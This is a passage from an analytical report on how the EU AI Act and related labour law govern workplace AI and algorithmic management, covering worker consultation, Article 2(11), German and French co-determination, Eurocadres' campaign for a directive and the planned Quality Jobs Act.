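Under the Parliament's text, this firm would probably have had to consult its workers, but the wording is ambiguous. The text required employers to consult "in accordance with" Directive 2002/14/EC. That could mean that every employer had to follow the directive's method, or that only employers large enough to meet the directive's thresholds had to consult. On the second reading, this firm would not have had to consult in a country that uses the 50-employee threshold.

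The impact assessment might have mattered more to these engineers than the consultation. Because their consultancy was small, it would not have had to involve their representatives in the assessment. But it would have had to write a detailed plan for reducing any harm it found, and if it could not, it would have had to leave the software switched off and inform the authorities. None of the consultation rules could force an employer to do that. However, the firm would have judged its own plan, and a manager who has already paid for the software is likely to approve it.

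Under the final law, a firm with 40 employees at one site could satisfy Article 26(7) with one email to the staff and their two representatives. It must also consult the representatives under Directive 2002/14/EC if its country applies the threshold of 20 employees per site, rather than 50 per company, and the software substantially changes the organisation of work. The representatives can then demand a meeting and a reply. If the firm spread its 40 employees over three offices with fewer than 20 in each, it would fall below both thresholds.

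In those last two cases, Eurocadres' warning is close to the truth, unless national law goes further. The representatives could still raise concerns about stress under the health and safety rules. But if they think the software penalises engineers who take on difficult projects, neither the Act nor Directive 2002/14/EC obliges the firm to discuss it with them.

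## Does the Act allow stricter rules, and what did Eurocadres want next?

Article 2(11) of the final Act, the more-favourable clause, allows countries to pass laws that protect workers better than the Act does, and allows unions and employers to agree on better terms. But the clause creates no such rules itself, and Eurocadres wanted a separate EU law on AI at work.

### How a minimum could have become a maximum

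Labour lawyers had feared that the Act, as an internal market law, would override stricter national rules. For example, if a country requires employers to get the works council's agreement before installing performance software, an employer could have argued in court that the Act already sets uniform conditions for using such software and that countries cannot add to them.

Article 114 of the treaty, the Act's main legal basis, lets a country keep stricter rules that protect the working environment if it notifies the Commission and the Commission approves them. To introduce new rules, the country also needs new scientific evidence of a problem specific to it, a test that very few labour laws would pass.

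However, the second paragraph of Article 114 excludes measures on "the rights and interests of employed persons" from the power to harmonise. On that reading, the Act could never have overridden works council law. This is a good argument, but a works council might have needed years of litigation to win on it, and the software would have stayed in use in the meantime. Some rules are also hard to classify. For example, a union and a software company would disagree about whether a ban on the company's monitoring software is labour law or a trade barrier.

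### From the opening clause to Article 2(11)

The Commission's 2021 draft did not address the problem. In June 2023 the Parliament added a clause that the ETUC welcomed as an "opening clause for national legislators". It also added a duty to consult workers, which was dropped in the trilogue, but the opening clause became Article 2(11) with almost the same wording. Governments probably found the clause easy to accept because it confirmed their own powers and required nothing of them.

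Eurocadres had good reason to want the clause, but did not ask for it in its statement on the negotiations or mention it in its January 2024 article on the Act. The demand is therefore best attributed to the ETUC and the Parliament.

Article 2(11) lets the EU and its member states keep or introduce rules that are "more favourable to workers in terms of protecting their rights", and encourage or allow more favourable collective agreements. industriAll Europe counted this among the improvements in the final text, though it was unhappy about the loss of consultation.

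The clause covers only "the use of AI systems by employers". A country can therefore ban employers from scoring staff on their emails, or require them to negotiate first. It would have a much weaker legal case for requiring software companies to have their products certified by an outside body, as the DGB and the ETUC had wanted, because that rule would apply to providers.

"More favourable" can also be hard to judge. A union might accept software that scores every employee in return for a promise that nobody will lose their job because of a score. Some employees would welcome that deal, but others would rather not be scored at all. The Act does not explain how a court should compare the deal with having no scoring.

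An employee cannot use Article 2(11) to demand anything from an employer. She needs a national law or a collective agreement, so the clause does not help her in a country with weak laws and few agreements.

### What national law can add

German law shows how strict the national rules protected by the clause can be. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement before it introduces technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides cannot agree, the decision goes to a conciliation committee made up of equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. Since 2021, a works council that has to assess AI can call in an expert without first proving that it needs one.

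If the engineering consultancy with 40 employees were in Germany, its staff could elect a works council, as they can in any establishment with at least five permanent employees. The works council could block the scoring software until it and the firm agreed on which data the software uses and who sees the results, or until the committee settled the matter.

German law has gaps too. In January 2024 the labour court in Hamburg refused to stop a company from letting its staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The employer could not monitor what staff did in those accounts, so the works council had no right of co-determination. A more awkward gap for Eurocadres is that the Works Constitution Act does not apply to senior executives. They can elect their own committees, but these have only weaker rights to information and consultation. A head of division may therefore have less say than her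 staff about being scored by software.

French law requires companies with at least 50 employees to consult their works council, the *comité social et économique*, before introducing new technology, but not to obtain its agreement. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre applied this rule to a company that had started piloting several AI tools before the consultation ended. The company argued that it was only experimenting, but the court found that it had begun to introduce the tools because some employees were already using them. The court ordered the company to suspend the tools until the consultation ended.

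The order delayed the company but did not give employees a veto, since the company could go ahead once the works council had given its opinion, even a negative one. This is still more than Article 26(7) of the Act provides, which is only a right to be informed. The French duty to consult also applies whether or not the Act classes a tool as high-risk.

Both rules are much older than the Act, and the clause mainly ensures that the Act doesn't override them. Professionals in countries without such laws still depend on the EU's general rules on consultation, which is the best reason for a further EU law.

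### What Eurocadres made of the outcome

By the autumn of 2023, Eurocadres had more or less given up on the Act as a way to protect workers. In its statement on the negotiations, it expected "basic oversight" to disappear from the text and wanted a separate law to be a political priority in the 2024 European elections and for the next Commission. The resolution of 16 November was titled "Legislation needed on AI at work".

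Four weeks later, negotiators reached a deal on another law, the Platform Work Directive, which covers people who work through apps such as those for food delivery. Eurocadres' *Platform workers’ rights delivered after lengthy debate* (2023) called the deal a "milestone victory" but added that a standalone directive on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work or to decide about workers, was still needed. According to the article, platforms would have to:

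- tell workers and their representatives how their systems work
- leave decisions such as dismissals to humans
- assess how the systems affect working conditions, health and safety, and fundamental rights
- stop collecting data on workers' emotional state or private conversations

The deal also protected the people who supervise the software from "any unfavourable treatment", wording similar to what the AI Act's drafters had dropped. This may be the directive's most useful rule for managers.

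Eurocadres celebrated the December deal too early, because governments then failed to approve it. The version that the EU adopted in 2024 dropped the common list of criteria for deciding who counts as an employee, but it kept the chapter on algorithmic management, which gave unions a model for the rest of the workforce.

Eurocadres discussed the AI Act in a webinar on 23 January 2024, held with AEQUITAS, an EU-funded project on fairness in AI. Käthe Munk Ryom, a Eurocadres vice-president from the Danish organisation AC, spoke about the effect on workplaces. As Eurocadres' *AI Act’s impact analysed in online event* (2024) summarises her talk, the Act does not address all the risks that AI may pose to workers, but it "offers other ways to address problematic or unethical AI use". She wanted further legislation to close possible loopholes, along with training and tools for assessing AI systems.

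This is milder than the previous autumn's statement, which had called the Act's workplace rules weak even before the compromises. The article does not name the "other ways". Article 2(11) and the ban on inferring emotions at work might be among them, but that is a guess. Training and assessment tools suit Eurocadres' members well, since some of them will have to run these systems whatever the law requires.

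In the same article, Eurocadres promises to keep calling for a European directive on algorithmic management. In the autumn it had asked for a "standalone European regulation". In EU law, a regulation applies directly, whereas each country writes a directive into its own law. Eurocadres probably meant "regulation" in the everyday sense, because later in the same statement it asked for a "standalone text".

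### The case for a directive under Article 153

The ETUC worked out the legal argument for a directive in a resolution of 6 December 2022, the day the governments agreed their position on the AI Act. It called the Act unsuitable for regulating AI in the workplace and asked for a directive based on Article 153 of the treaty, with minimum standards for how companies design and use algorithmic systems in employment (ETUC, 2022).

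Article 153 gives the EU its main power over working conditions, health and safety at work, and the information and consultation of workers. The treaty allows countries to go further than directives under this article, so such a directive would not need a clause like Article 2(11). It would also be a social policy measure, so the Commission would have to consult Eurocadres on it, which it did not have to do for the AI Act.

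A directive on "algorithmic systems" could also cover more software than the AI Act, which does not apply to programs that only follow rules written by people. A program that deducts five points for every late arrival may fall outside the Act, although it can keep someone from being promoted just as easily as a learning system can. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, the labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) describe such systems as a gap in the Act's coverage. They want employers to assess the risks before and during use, offer independent human review, and remain responsible for software they buy from others.

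Article 153 excludes pay, so a directive based on it could probably require an employer to explain the software behind a bonus but could not set the size of the bonus. Rules on co-determination need the agreement of every government, which makes an EU-wide right like Germany's very unlikely. Eurocadres' January article does not discuss these limits or name a treaty article.

### Why employers object

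Employers' organisations mostly answer that the EU already has enough rules. SGI Europe, which represents employers in public services, wants the EU to apply its existing rules coherently rather than multiply "new regulatory instruments". It also argues that good jobs develop best through dialogue between unions and employers, which is consistent with its signing of the 2020 framework agreement on digitalisation. Agence Europe's *Quality jobs* reports a similar split between the ETUC and BusinessEurope, the largest employers' confederation, over whether new legislation is necessary.

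An employer that buys scoring software may indeed already have to comply with the AI Act, the GDPR, discrimination law, health and safety law, and the rules on consultation. The employment part of the AI Act does not apply yet, so nobody knows how well it works. But most of these laws are not about how a company organises work. As Aloisi and De Stefano point out, a system can comply with the GDPR and still impose unfair schedules or excessive pressure.

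Another objection is that new rules would fragment the market. Each country would write the directive into its own law, and some would add to it, so a company with offices in ten countries might need ten procedures for introducing the same program. This is a real drawback, but labour law already differs between countries, and Article 2(11) lets the differences grow. A common minimum might even reduce fragmentation, because it would leave the stricter countries as they are and bring the others closer to them.

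There is some evidence that consultation doesn't have to slow companies down. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consulting workers improved job quality and preserved productivity gains. An experiment is better evidence than the OECD report the ETUC had cited, but three firms is a very small sample, and German firms are more used to works councils than most.

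### A delay, and a new proposal

The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year to postpone them. Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for hiring and managing staff, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. This gives employers another sixteen months before Article 26(7) requires them to tell their staff about a high-risk system. Countries can already pass better rules of their own, because Article 2(11) has applied since February 2025.

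The delay weakens the employers' argument because workers cannot yet rely on one of the main laws that supposedly protect them. When the Parliament voted on its version of the amendments, the ETUC argued in a statement published by industriAll Europe that the vote strengthened the case for separate legislation, though it conceded that the Parliament had kept the duty to promote AI literacy among staff.

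By then the Parliament had also asked for a separate law. On 17 December 2025 it voted by 451 to 45, with 153 abstentions, for a resolution asking the Commission to carry out an impact assessment and then propose rules on algorithmic management. The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) summarises the resolution. The Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself, but the treaty lets it make such a request, and the Commission must give reasons if it refuses. The Commission confirmed that it would respond with a legislative act, "pending the conclusions of the consultation of the social partners". Agence Europe called the Commission's intentions vague, which seems fair, as the reply did not commit it to any particular rule.

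The planned law is the Quality Jobs Act, which Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced in September 2025. The Commission consulted the social partners on it in two stages. According to the European Commission (2026), 12 trade union organisations and 22 employers' organisations took part in the first stage, in December 2025 and January 2026. The second stage ran from 20 July to 28 September 2026. On the day of the Parliament's vote, the ETUC had called for the Act to include binding legislation on AI at work, in a statement published by industriAll Europe.

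Algorithmic management and AI at work form one of five priority areas, alongside health and safety, subcontracting, the digital and green transitions, and enforcement. *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, a law firm's note from late August (Angene, 2026), described it as still open whether the Commission would propose new measures in all five areas and whether these would form a single directive.

Agence Europe reports that member states are also split on whether AI at work needs new rules. Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission vice-president in charge, has promised them the "right balance". Meanwhile, in an October 2026 survey cited by Aloisi and De Stefano, 42% of small and medium-sized companies and somewhat larger "mid-caps" in the EU already used AI or algorithmic management, and 36% named performance monitoring among their current uses.

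At the end of November 2026, the Commission had not yet adopted its proposal. Mînzatu hoped it would do so in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management. Until the text is published, Eurocadres cannot tell whether the chapter amounts to the directive it has wanted since 2023. Once the proposal is adopted, the Parliament and the governments would have to agree on it, and each country would need time to write it into national law. The Platform Work Directive took five years from the Commission's proposal to the deadline for national laws. At that pace, a directive proposed in December 2026 would apply in workplaces at the end of 2031.
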